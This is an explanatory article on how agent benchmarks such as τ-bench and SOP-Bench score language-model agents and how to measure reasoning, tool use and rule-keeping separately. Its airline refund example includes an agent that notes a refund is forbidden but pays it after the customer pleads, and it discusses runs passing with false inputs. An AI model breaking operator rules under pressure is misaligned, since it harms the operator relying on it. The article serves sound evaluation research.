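# Measuring procedural reasoning, tool use and constraint adherence separately in language model agents

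## How agent benchmarks work and what they score

A language model agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and carry out office procedures. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed test of success. Each attempt by an agent at a task is called a run, and the usual headline figure is the task success rate, the share of runs that pass the benchmark's test. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a survey by Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), calls task completion the predominant measure of agent performance but notes the complaint that it gives little insight into why agents fail.

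That single score depends on at least three abilities. The agent must work out which steps the task needs, use its tools correctly, and follow its operator's rules. A failure in any of these can make the whole run fail.

### Tools, traces and policies

A language model only produces text, so it cannot look up a booking or move money by itself. A developer gives it descriptions of tools, which are programs with a name and a list of inputs. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

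In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, the request, or tool call, contains an identifier for matching the result to the request, the tool's name, and an input object with the arguments. A call to refund an airline booking might have the name `issue_refund` and the input `{"booking_id": "K7QX2M", "amount": 240}`. The trace is the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls and tool results.

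Many agents also work under a policy, which is the set of written rules and procedures the operator gives them for a task or domain. Software enforces some of these rules and leaves others to the agent. In the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the tools return an error if the agent tries to charge a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. The tools do not check the airline's cancellation rules, and the policy requires the agent to check them itself before calling the cancellation tool. Only the rules left to the agent can test whether it obeys, since it cannot break a rule that the software enforces.

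Many later studies reuse the τ-bench design. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. The agent has the policy, the tools and the conversation, and it can read or change the company's database only through the tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the correct one. Researchers at the customer-service company Sierra wrote 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks for τ-bench, and worded each script so that only one final database could be correct under the policy. *T1-Bench* (2026) applies the same design to more kinds of service. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated customer tools as well, and compares agents with and without a customer to guide. Amazon's SOP-Bench covers industrial operating procedures instead of customer service.

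### A refund request and three ways to fail it

In a task in the style of τ-bench, a customer asks an airline's agent to refund booking K7QX2M, a flight that the airline has cancelled. Later the customer asks for a refund on a second booking, M3TR8D, a month-old economy ticket without insurance on a flight that is still running. The policy requires an identity check, an eligibility check on the booking, and an explicit yes from the customer before the agent writes any refund to the database. Only K7QX2M is eligible, because the airline cancelled that flight. The refund tool checks none of this and pays out on any valid booking number. The correct final database therefore has one new refund, on K7QX2M, and no other change.

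In one failed run, the agent verifies the customer, looks up K7QX2M, gets confirmation and pays. When the second request arrives, for M3TR8D, it asks for confirmation and pays again without opening the booking's record. The trace contains no sign that it had worked out that the eligibility check applies to each booking.

Another agent plans the job correctly. It checks both bookings, declines the second refund and gets the customer's approval for the first. Then it calls the right tool with the wrong booking number, M3TR8D.

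In the last run, the agent checks both bookings and writes in its reasoning that the policy rules out a refund on M3TR8D, but it issues the refund anyway after the customer pleads.

All three runs score zero. The first and last also leave identical databases, although one agent missed a step and the other did that step but ignored the result. Each agent needs a different fix, but a developer can't tell which from the score.

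Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail runs by an agent using GPT-4o, the best model they tested. They attributed four failures to faulty task scripts. Of the other 36, 55% involved a wrong argument or wrong information for the customer, 25% a wrong decision about which action to take, and 19% a compound request that the agent only partly finished. In one of the wrong-decision runs, a customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The policy allows one exchange call per order and requires the agent to collect all the items first. The agent exchanged only the keyboard, and its later call for the thermostat failed.

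The label "wrong decision" makes it hard to tell which ability failed in that run. The agent may not have formed the right plan, or it may have recognized the rule and acted against it. The "wrong argument" label is also ambiguous. In one run with that label, a customer wanted a dimmer lamp, and the agent offered a model as bright as the old one. The tool call then contained the wrong item number, but the mistake was in reasoning about the catalogue.

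### Checking the result and checking the path

An outcome check tests only the final answer or the final state of the database. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. τ-bench multiplies two terms, each 0 or 1, so an agent must pass both checks to score 1: the final database must match the correct one exactly, and the agent's messages must contain every piece of information the task required, such as a price.

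The method is fast, needs no human judgement once the answer key exists, and lets the agent hold the conversation in its own way. However, it does not check most of what happens during the conversation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could breach the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still score 1. In the airline task, an agent that skipped both the identity check and the confirmation, then refunded K7QX2M and nothing else, would also pass.

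Tasks where the right answer is a refusal have a further problem, because the correct final database is often the unchanged one. If the customer had asked only about M3TR8D, for example, an agent could have passed without doing anything. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a trivial agent that returned empty responses on τ-bench's airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, more than a GPT-4o agent did.

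A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard for a corrected version of the benchmark, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Some of the discarded keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that obeyed the policy scored zero. The leading agent scores 83.1% on the remaining tasks. GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested for the benchmark's release in June 2024, scored about 35% on the original 50, though the change of tasks accounts for some of that gap. Sierra, the benchmark's maker, incorporated corrections to the original tasks in *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026.

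A trace check tests what happened during the run, such as which calls the agent made and in what order. In the Anthropic guide's refund example, the grader requires calls to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100, and send a confirmation. A separate outcome check looks for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Simple programs can run checks like these. For rules that are harder to write as code, some researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the trace and grades it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had one read full τ-bench traces for four kinds of violation: unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks, and giving way to customers who try to get around the policy. Wrong amounts were the most common. The researchers caution that LLM judges have reliability problems of their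 own.

Trace checks can also do more than decide pass or fail. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of 191 long tasks, uses human-made graphs of the evidence that an agent may legitimately need. Each recorded tool call earns credit if it obtains some of that evidence or is a step towards obtaining it. The UK's AI Security Institute reads traces because bugs sometimes stop an agent from solving a task, in which case the pass rate alone would understate what the agent can do.

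The main objection to trace checks is that they can fail agents that did the job well. Anthropic found that tests requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls are brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. It says it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. That is sound when the order of steps does not matter, such as whether the agent looks up K7QX2M before or after M3TR8D. But the policy requires the customer's agreement before a refund, so an agent that issues the refund first has done the job wrongly, whatever the database looks like afterwards. A fair trace check would test only the steps that the policy requires.

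Benchmark designers can sometimes write tasks in which checking the outcome also tests whether the agent followed the right steps. Sierra describes a banking task in which a customer disputes a transaction and requests a higher credit limit. The two policies interact, and the order of the steps matters. An agent that skips or misorders a step leaves the database in the wrong final state, which an outcome check catches. This method can't test steps that don't change the database, such as asking the customer for confirmation.

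### One success or k in a row

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next because its output and the simulated customer's both vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues observe that agent benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from a single run. When they ran each task five times, agents that could solve a task often did not solve it consistently.

Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all k independent runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. As k grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises. Over three runs, an agent with a 75% chance of success on each has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and more than a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

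To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of groups of k runs in which every run passed. With six successes in eight runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%.

Because pass^k averages across tasks last, it also depends on how an agent's failures are spread among them. Suppose one agent always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, while another passes every task half the time. Both have a 50% success rate, but for k = 8 the first scores 50% and the second scores 0.4%. GPT-4o was between these extremes in 2024. It passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run, and its pass^8 was a little under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%.

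For a company that deploys an agent, pass^k is the more realistic measure. But it only repeats the benchmark's test, so it misses any failure the test doesn't check for. An agent that refunds the right booking every time but never asks for confirmation would have a perfect pass^8.

### The three abilities

The three failed refund runs correspond to three working definitions:

- Procedural reasoning is working out which steps a task needs and in what order, and carrying them through while keeping track of intermediate results.
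- Tool use is deciding whether to call a tool, choosing it, filling in its arguments, and using what it returns.
- Constraint adherence is keeping to stated limits on how a task may be done, whether or not breaking them would help to finish it.

Mohammadi and colleagues make similar distinctions. They limit tool use to handling a single tool, treat ordering several tools as planning, and put compliance in a separate category, safety.

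These kinds of fault are easier to separate in theory than in a trace. The agent that entered M3TR8D in the refund call may have filled in the field carelessly, a fault of tool use, or lost track of which booking it had cleared, a fault of procedural reasoning. The call would look the same either way. Even the agent that paid a refund it had just called forbidden is a clear case only because it wrote down its reasoning.

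Whether benchmarks should measure procedural reasoning, tool use and constraint adherence separately depends on how closely the three are correlated across agents. If the correlation is strong, a single score loses little information and takes much less work to produce. If it is weak, two agents with the same success rate can be quite different to work with. One may need a better description of its tools, while the other may pay out money it shouldn't when a user repeats a request.

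## What a single success rate hides

Suppose a run succeeds only if the agent works out the right steps (R), uses its tools correctly (T) and keeps to the rules (C). The success rate is then a product of three factors:

P(success) = P(R) × P(T given R) × P(C given R and T)

The success rate is the product of three factors. The first is the share of runs with the right steps, the second is the share of those runs in which the agent also used its tools correctly, and the third is the share of the remaining runs in which it also kept the rules. This follows from the chain rule of probability, so it holds whether or not the three abilities are statistically independent, but it assumes that the benchmark checks all three. If a benchmark leaves a rule unchecked, as τ-bench does with customer confirmation, the published success rate can be higher than the product.

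### Two agents with the same score

Two imaginary airline agents each attempt 1,000 tasks:

| | Right steps | Tools correct, given right steps | Rules kept, given both | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 95% | 55% | 49.6% |
| Agent B | 55% | 95% | 95% | 49.6% |

In about 406 of its runs, agent A does everything right except that it breaks a rule. Agent B does that in only about 26 runs, but it gets the steps wrong in 450. The two agents also need different improvements. If agent A followed the rules 95% of the time, its success rate would rise to 86%. Agent B's success rate would rise to only 52% even if it never broke a rule.

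Neither row of the table can be worked out from the 49.6% score alone, because the score gives one equation for three unknowns. The score does set a minimum for each factor, since multiplying by a probability never makes a number larger. The factors are therefore less ambiguous when the score is high. At 95%, each factor must be at least 95%, while at 50%, each could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

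Real agents can differ in this way too. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it as an agent. One harness, Codex, had a success rate 1.5 percentage points higher than another, OpenClaw. Codex had 5.9 points more runs that timed out and 3.4 points more that finished the task but broke a rule. However, it had 10.9 points fewer runs that stayed unfinished for other reasons. A company that cared mostly about compliance might prefer OpenClaw, despite its lower success rate. These categories describe only how runs ended, and an agent can time out because of a bad plan or trouble with a tool.

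A weakness of the formula is that the value of each factor depends on the order in which the factors are written. Suppose an agent passes 50 runs out of 100, and in each of the other 50 it both plans badly and breaks a rule. With reasoning first, P(R) is 50% and the rule factor is 100%, so the agent appears to follow rules but reason badly. With rules first, the same runs give 50% for rules and 100% for reasoning.

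Mixed failures like these are common. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work with tools such as calendars and email, allows several error labels per failed run. Its analysts found a tool failure in 95.4% of failed runs, a badly formatted output in 75.0%, and a failure to pick the right source or reconcile conflicting records in 69.7%. Across the seven categories reported, the average failed run has more than four labels. The most common label, "tool failure", reveals little about the cause because it includes any missing or incomplete write to a real tool. An agent that never planned to update the calendar would get the same label as one that tried and filled in the wrong date.

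### How small errors compound

An agent can have a mediocre success rate without being weak in any one ability. For example, an agent might make a reasoning error on 1% of steps, make a tool error on 1%, and break a rule on 1%. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the run, the agent completes a single step without error about 97% of the time (0.99³). Over twenty steps it has to avoid sixty possible errors, so its success rate is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. That is close to the scores of agents A and B, although this agent is 99% reliable in each ability on any given step.

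The same arithmetic magnifies small differences in per-step accuracy. Over twenty steps, an agent that gets 99% of steps right succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 36% for one that gets 95% right and 12% for one that gets 90% right. Task length matters as much as ability here. The agent with three 1% error rates would score 86% on five-step tasks, and lengthening the tasks to twenty steps would lower its score by 31 points.

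Real agents sometimes notice a mistake and fix it, which would make these figures too low. But the figures may also be too high. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, suggests that success falls faster with task length than a constant error rate predicts, because most agents have limited ability to detect and undo an early error. That explanation seems incomplete, because the constant-rate calculation already assumes that agents never recover. For success to fall faster, the error rate must rise during the run, perhaps because one mistake leads to others. The synthesis is more convincing on a related pattern. Agents that get most individual tool calls right, or satisfy most individual planning constraints, often fail the whole task, which compounding errors alone would produce.

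### SOP-Bench and its three metrics

Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) say that Amazon's *SOP-Bench* captures the three abilities as separate dimensions. It contains 2,411 tasks based on standard operating procedures, the written instructions that companies give staff for jobs such as registering a patient or inspecting an aircraft. Industry experts drafted the procedures. A language model then refined them and generated the data and tools, and people checked the results. The tools are mock-ups that return stored answers.

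The researchers tested 11 models with two kinds of agent. The function-calling agent requests tools directly. The ReAct agent writes a thought before each tool call and reads the result before its next thought.

SOP-Bench has three metrics. If a procedure has *n* tasks, the agent marks *n_c* of them as complete, and *n_a* of those are correct, then:

- the execution completion rate is *n_c* / *n*
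- the conditional task success rate is *n_a* / *n_c*
- the task success rate is *n_a* / *n*

SOP-Bench's third metric is the product of the first two, which measure how often an agent finishes and how often its finished runs are right. Both depend on all three abilities. An agent may fail to finish because it lost its place in the procedure or because it kept sending a tool invalid arguments. The three failed refund runs in the airline example would all count as complete and wrong.

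For stronger models, the split adds almost no information. Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2025, marked at least 99% of tasks complete on every procedure with both kinds of agent, so its conditional and overall success rates are nearly the same.

Success on SOP-Bench is also a poor measure of tool use. In the first version of their paper, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) counted tool errors in the logs of two procedures. One of them, video classification, offers 25 tools, but a task needs only five. The function-calling agent had a task success rate of 52% on this procedure, even though it called at least one wrong tool in every run and 74.8% of its tool calls failed.

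Some runs pass because of a flaw in the scoring. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that blocks non-compliant tool calls, reports this flaw in the patient-intake procedure. The agent is supposed to look up details such as the patient's insurance status, then enter them in a mock registration tool. The tool ignores what the agent enters and returns the correct stored answer for that patient. The scorer doesn't check the arguments of tool calls either, so an agent can enter a false insurance status and pass.

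Anand and colleagues ran 35 patient-intake tasks five times each with small open-weight models. Among the runs that SOP-Bench counted as successes, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's had registration inputs that did not match the lookups. Larger models may make this error less often, but we can't tell from their scores. Nine combinations of model and agent scored 100% on patient intake in Amazon's own tests, and would have done so whatever they entered in the registration tool.

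Like other outcome checks, SOP-Bench tests adherence to a constraint only when breaking it changes the answer, as with a threshold that decides whether to close an account. Nandi and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They leave to future research metrics for planning steps, matching tools to steps and calling tools accurately.

### What differences between domains can prove

Nandi and colleagues base their argument for separate dimensions on how scores vary by domain. They report average success rates from 27.8% on video annotation to 94.3% on the easier of two procedures for detecting referral abuse, in which people create fake accounts to collect rewards. They conclude that success in one domain does not reliably transfer to others, and write that this validates their goal of capturing "orthogonal dimensions of procedural reasoning, tool use, and constraint adherence". Orthogonal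 dimensions can vary independently of each other.

The range of averages does not support that conclusion, because the averages would vary widely even if agents differed in only one general ability and some procedures were harder than others. For example, the agent with three 1% error rates scores 86% on short tasks and 55% on long ones.

Changes in ranking are better evidence, and SOP-Bench has some large ones. Llama 3.3 70B scores highest on customer service, at 79%, but gets only 8.5% on the harder referral procedure. GPT OSS 120B comes first on video annotation, with 58%, but near the bottom on that referral procedure, with 18.5%. Reversals this large would be unlikely if the agents differed only in overall ability, so they probably differ in more than one way.

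A difference in success rate doesn't show that two models differ in reasoning, tool use or constraint adherence. Changing only the agent software can move a score more than most changes of model. On aircraft inspection, with the same procedure and tools, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 97% as a ReAct agent and 23% as a function-calling agent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13% and 51%. The scores don't show which of the three abilities, if any, accounts for these swings.

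The domains differ in several ways at once. This table uses only the ReAct results for Claude 4 Opus, so the agent is the same in every domain. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

| Procedure | Tools | Length (tokens) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient intake | 6 | 753 | 100% |
| Aircraft inspection | 7 | 834 | 97% |
| Referral abuse, easier | 3 | 1,502 | 97% |
| Referral abuse, harder | 6 | 2,576 | 96% |
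| Video classification | 25 | 1,249 | 94% |
| Warehouse inspection | 12 | 653 | 65% |
| Customer service | 10 | 1,457 | 56% |
| Video annotation | 26 | 4,492 | 38% |
| Know your business | 8 | 1,359 | 31% |
| Content flagging | 4 | 850 | 27% |

Video annotation has the most tools and the longest text, so its low score could come from either. But video classification has almost as many tools and scores 94%. Content flagging has few tools, a short text and the lowest score of all. Nandi and colleagues say that it contains ambiguous conditions, in which the agent has to interpret thresholds that the text doesn't spell out. It could therefore be testing reasoning, adherence to rules, or the ability to guess what the writer meant.

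*One Step at a Time* (2026), which uses a public release of SOP-Bench with 2,163 tasks, starts from the last of these possibilities. Its central hypothesis is that a lack of specific instructions causes agents more trouble than the complexity of the procedure does. If so, success rates vary between domains partly because some procedures are better written than others. Human judgements of difficulty don't settle the matter. In the 2025 version, three experts rated each procedure for ease of understanding, ambiguity and complexity of reasoning, but their combined rating barely correlated with either agent's success rate.

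Some of the averages also need correcting. The 2026 paper gives an average of 33.4% for aircraft inspection, which places it among the hardest procedures, but the 17 individual results listed for it average about 63%.

### What the ablations add

Nandi and colleagues report three ablations, which are tests that change or remove one part of a system to see what difference it makes. The first is the most convincing. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a ReAct agent on video annotation with only the six tools the task needs, and it succeeded 37% of the time. When they added 20 distractor tools, success fell to 20.8%.

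The formula is more useful here because the procedure and the model stayed the same. If the extra tools affected only the tool factor, the other two factors cancel when one score is divided by the other, and the distractors cut the tool factor to 56% of its earlier value (20.8 / 37). But the descriptions of 20 more tools also give the model more text to read, which could affect its reasoning. The result covers only one model and one procedure. The agent failed 63% of tasks even when it had only the right tools, so choosing among too many tools can't be its main problem.

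The second comparison uses the two referral procedures. Nandi and colleagues' table lists three tools for the easier version and six for the harder one, and the appendix describes 13 additional input fields. This contradicts their claim that the procedures have identical inputs and tool interfaces and differ only in logical complexity. The harder version also has about 70% more text and seven possible enforcement actions instead of three. Any difference in score could come from the logic, the tools or the amount of information.

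For Claude 4 Opus, there was almost no difference to explain. Its success rate went from 95% to 98% as a function-calling agent and from 97% to 96% as a ReAct agent, though it took considerably longer. Nandi and colleagues interpret this as robustness to complexity. Other agents did much worse on the harder version:

| Agent | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, function-calling | 96% | 97% |
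| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReAct | 69.5% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ReAct | 52.5% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1, ReAct | 52.5% | 6% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 97% in one format, so it could clearly handle the harder logic. Its much lower score in the other format must have something to do with the ReAct software. According to the appendix, that software extracts each tool call from the model's text by pattern matching, so formatting errors may partly explain the drop.

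The third comparison is between video annotation and the harder referral procedure. The video procedure has 4,492 tokens, eight steps and two branching points, and agents average a 28% success rate on it. The referral procedure has 2,576 tokens, 28 steps and 12 decision points, and agents average 84%. Nandi and colleagues suggest that agents may find it harder to extract information from a long text than to follow conditional rules. They concede that the procedures also differ in domain and number of tools, and that separating the effects of context length and branching would require controlled variants of one procedure.

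Compounding errors alone can't explain these figures, because the 28-step procedure has the higher score despite having more steps. Assuming a constant error rate within each procedure, its average corresponds to about 99.4% success per step, compared with 85% for the eight-step video procedure. The steps must differ greatly in difficulty, but the scores don't show why.

### Breaking a score down by task label

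Another way to break down a total score is to label each task with the abilities it requires and report a score for each label. *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten labels, including planning and decision making, tool use, and reliability and safety. It tests 22 models on 644 tasks from many industries. An LLM judge grades most of the tasks against a checklist, and the agent must satisfy every item to pass.

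Models with similar overall scores can differ widely on one type of task. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 57.1%, 56.8% and 56.5% overall, but 65%, 27% and 38% on tasks that involve scheduling, allocation or optimization. GLM-5.2 made up the difference on a larger set of single-request tasks, where it scored 69%. There are only 60 optimization tasks, so the scores on them are imprecise, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

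Scores for abilities are harder to interpret than scores for kinds of task, because a task can have several ability labels and counts towards every one of them. For example, an agent might never misuse a tool but plan badly, failing half of all tasks that need a plan. If 90 of the 100 tasks labelled "tool use" are also labelled "planning", the agent passes the ten that need no plan and 45 of the others, so it scores 55% for tool use. It scores 50% on the 90 planning tasks, and a reader would conclude that it was mediocre at both abilities.

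This overlap is hard to avoid in realistic tasks. In one OmniaBench example, an agent had to confirm who was involved in a lawsuit, check that a memo was the current version, look for faults in the chain of evidence and add a new item to the file. Its first attempt to add the item failed because the identification number was already in use, so it tried again with another. The task required planning, tool use, record-keeping and error recovery, and the single pass counts equally towards each of the task's labels.

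The labels' definitions also overlap. Respecting constraints falls under planning, domain constraints under task understanding, and compliance with constraints under reliability and safety. No label covers constraint adherence alone. Tool use includes coordinating several calls, which depends at least partly on working out the right steps.

The ability scores in OmniaBench average results for whole tasks, which loses the detail in the checklists. The checklist items would be a better starting point because each is closer to a single ability. In the lawsuit task, one item covers whether the agent noticed that a piece of evidence was linked to itself, and another covers whether the new filing appears in the timeline. A score built from individual items could give an agent credit for finding the fault even if it then filed the evidence incorrectly. But an agent that never reached the filing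 step because of a bad plan would still lose the points for filing.

Shen and colleagues also sorted the errors of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, by type. They attribute 53.8% to reasoning, and conclude that basic tool use is a smaller problem than planning, keeping to constraints and correcting mistakes. The reasoning category includes constraint violations, which make up 16.5% of all errors. Counting these separately would lower reasoning's share to 37.3%, with no change in the agent's behaviour.

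## Procedural reasoning and how to test it without tools

"Procedural reasoning" covers three easily confused abilities: devising a procedure to reach a goal, understanding a procedure someone else wrote, and executing a procedure when every step is given. Understanding here means noticing when a step is missing, wrong or out of order.

The airline example shows that an agent can have one of these abilities without the others. Suppose a supervisor asks an agent to write a checklist for refund requests under the airline's policy. A correct checklist starts with the identity check and then, for every booking, has the agent open the record, check eligibility, ask the customer for an explicit yes and pay the refund. An agent that leaves out "for every booking" has failed to devise the procedure, but it might follow a finished checklist correctly and so decline the refund on M3TR8D. Another agent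 might devise a correct checklist but fail to execute it because it loses track of which of the six bookings it has cleared. A third might do neither reliably but still notice that a draft checklist puts the payment before the customer's yes.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, similarly distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). They argue that researchers have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. A model that follows the right plan for many steps before it makes a mistake evidently had the plan.

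Researchers can test all three abilities without working tools, which rules out failed tool calls as a cause of errors. Each of these component tests covers one part of the work and either removes or supplies the rest.

### Executing a procedure that is fully given

To test execution alone, a tester has to supply both the plan and the facts. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, do this with arithmetic. Each of their 55,000 examples gives a model two numbers, x and y, and a procedure of 5 to 95 steps. The procedure sets S_1 = x and S_2 = y, adds them to get S_3, and computes every later value by the rule

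S_t = S_i o_t S_j

Here o_t is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and S_i and S_j are earlier values. The answer is the value from the last step.

Each step takes its two inputs from y and the k most recent results, where k is a look-back parameter. At k = 1 the model needs only y and the result it has just computed, while at k = 7 it may need any of the last seven results.

This five-step example from the study has x = 8, y = 7 and k = 2:

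| Step | Instruction | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S_3 = S_1 + S_2 | 8 + 7 | 15 |
| 2 | S_4 = S_3 − S_2 | 15 − 7 | 8 |
| 3 | S_5 = S_4 − S_2 | 8 − 7 | 1 |
| 4 | S_6 = S_4 − S_2 | 8 − 7 | 1 |
| 5 | S_7 = S_2 + S_5 | 7 + 1 | 8 |

Step 5 uses S_5 rather than the more recent S_6, but a model that used S_6 by mistake or skipped step 4 would still answer 8. A model can also execute the steps correctly and give the wrong answer. Mistral 7B answered 12, then worked through all five steps correctly to get 8, and then repeated that the answer was 12. The final answer is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a model executed the steps, even in a test this simple.

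Panda and colleagues tested 15 models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. On average, 63% of first answers were right on 5-step procedures and 20% on 95-step ones. The researchers also checked the written working, counting a step as correct if the model applied the right operation to its own earlier values. For the ten models that usually show their working, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%.

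That second fall is less dramatic than it looks, because 28% of 95 steps is about 27 steps. A model with a constant 3.7% chance of error per step would, on average, get through 89% of a 5-step procedure before its first mistake and 27% of a 95-step one. So the figures fit a fixed error rate, and don't by themselves show that models get worse as they go along. (They are averages over ten quite different models, so some individual models may well get worse.)

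Arithmetic slips are the most common first error, but as length increases, mistakes in keeping track of values, such as using the wrong one or skipping a step, grow from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors. Increasing look-back also raises the share of first errors that come from using the wrong value, from about 15% at k = 1 to 22–26% at higher settings.

Some of the decline in accuracy has little to do with executing steps. The prompt included inconsistent instructions to show all working and to output only the final answer, as Panda and colleagues acknowledge. The scoring program counted answers it couldn't find as wrong, and these made up 29% of wrong answers at 5 steps and 43% at 95 steps. DeepSeek V3.2 got every step right in 95% of the outputs with stored working, but its first answer was right in only 82% of them. Repeated multiplication also produced numbers as large as 10^190. Large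 numbers don't explain the whole decline, though, because accuracy still fell from 60% on the shortest procedures to 34% on the longest when every value stayed below 100.

The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Panda and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which excludes Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The fall from 89% to 28% was measured on ten models, all with 30 billion parameters or fewer. On a subset with small inputs and k = 1, DeepSeek V3.2 answered 97% of examples correctly, Kimi K2.5 answered 99%, and the smallest model answered 15%.

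Sinha and colleagues tested stronger models on easier arithmetic. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words, then a list of words, and asked for the running total. GPT-5, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, could handle 2,176 words in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that had to answer directly, such as DeepSeek-V3, couldn't get past six words. The first three models, all from 2025, got past 95 steps, so the collapse that Panda and colleagues saw by that length is not a general limit on language models.

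The same researchers tested whether one mistake leads to others. They gave models a fake history of their own earlier answers, varied the share of errors in it, and measured accuracy at turn 100. More errors in the history led to more new errors, even in very large models. Prompting models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, but Qwen3's thinking models, trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, were unaffected. The effect may partly explain why agents' success in *Beyond the Leaderboard* fell faster with task length than a constant error rate predicts.

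### What a calculator would change

An agent with a calculator doesn't need to multiply large numbers unaided, so a developer can ignore most arithmetic slips. But the calculator won't help the agent remember which bookings it has cleared.

Pai and Xian (2026) separated the two problems in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. Exact tools did all the arithmetic. The model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order, over 64 rounds, and carry four large numbers correctly from one call to the next.

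On one hosting service, 34 runs produced a fingerprint and 21 of those (62%) were correct, which implies about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs never produced a fingerprint, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. That figure is probably too low, because the 71 include abandoned development runs.

In the runs with a wrong fingerprint, the tools worked every time, but the model passed them a wrong number. Its most common new mistake was mixing up the four numbers when moving them to their new positions at the end of a round. Several runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and all of them failed. In a harder version, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic, using the majority answer from three attempts. Runs in which the first copy had carried a number forward incorrectly still failed even when every arithmetic mistake by the second copy was corrected.

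So unaided arithmetic is the wrong thing to test in an agent, but the concern about long procedures remains. A better execution test would supply a calculator and score only the record-keeping, as Pai and Xian do, and would use more than one model and a fixed set of runs.

### Understanding a procedure that someone else wrote

An agent often has to make sense of instructions before it can follow them. Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPBENCH*, test this with 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow, on subjects from hair care to car maintenance. One of them explains how to blur the background in the Zoom app: open the app, join a meeting, tap the three-dot menu, tap "Virtual Background", tap "Blur". The researchers turn each procedure into five tasks:

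- choose the missing last step from four options
- choose a step missing from anywhere in the list, again from four options
- find a step that the researchers have swapped for one from another procedure
- put the shuffled steps back in order
- write the next step, given the start of the list

In a separate task, the models write the whole procedure from the goal alone. An LLM judge then decides whether the procedure contains a fault serious enough to prevent success. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B's instructions for turning ordinary flour into cake flour failed because they kept repeating the sifting step and left out the cornstarch.

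Every task draws on the same procedures, so a gap between two tasks is unlikely to be due to subject matter. These are results for six of the 14 configurations (12 models, two of them run in two modes), in percent:

| Model | Find the wrong step | Fill the gap | Reorder | Write a valid procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 | 73.6 | 63.0 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.1 | 78.2 | 58.7 | 84.5 |
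| Command A | 61.2 | 59.1 | 44.3 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9 | 24.9 | 45.3 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 49.9 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 49.7 | 28.2 | 38.0 | 11.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the best reordering score, 63.0%, in a comparison that includes no Claude models. On procedures with nine or more steps, it scores only 33.1%. An answer is marked wrong if any two steps are in the wrong order. Nine steps have 362,880 possible orders, so 33.1% is far above guessing, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 76.6 out of 100 on a measure of partial agreement for these long procedures.

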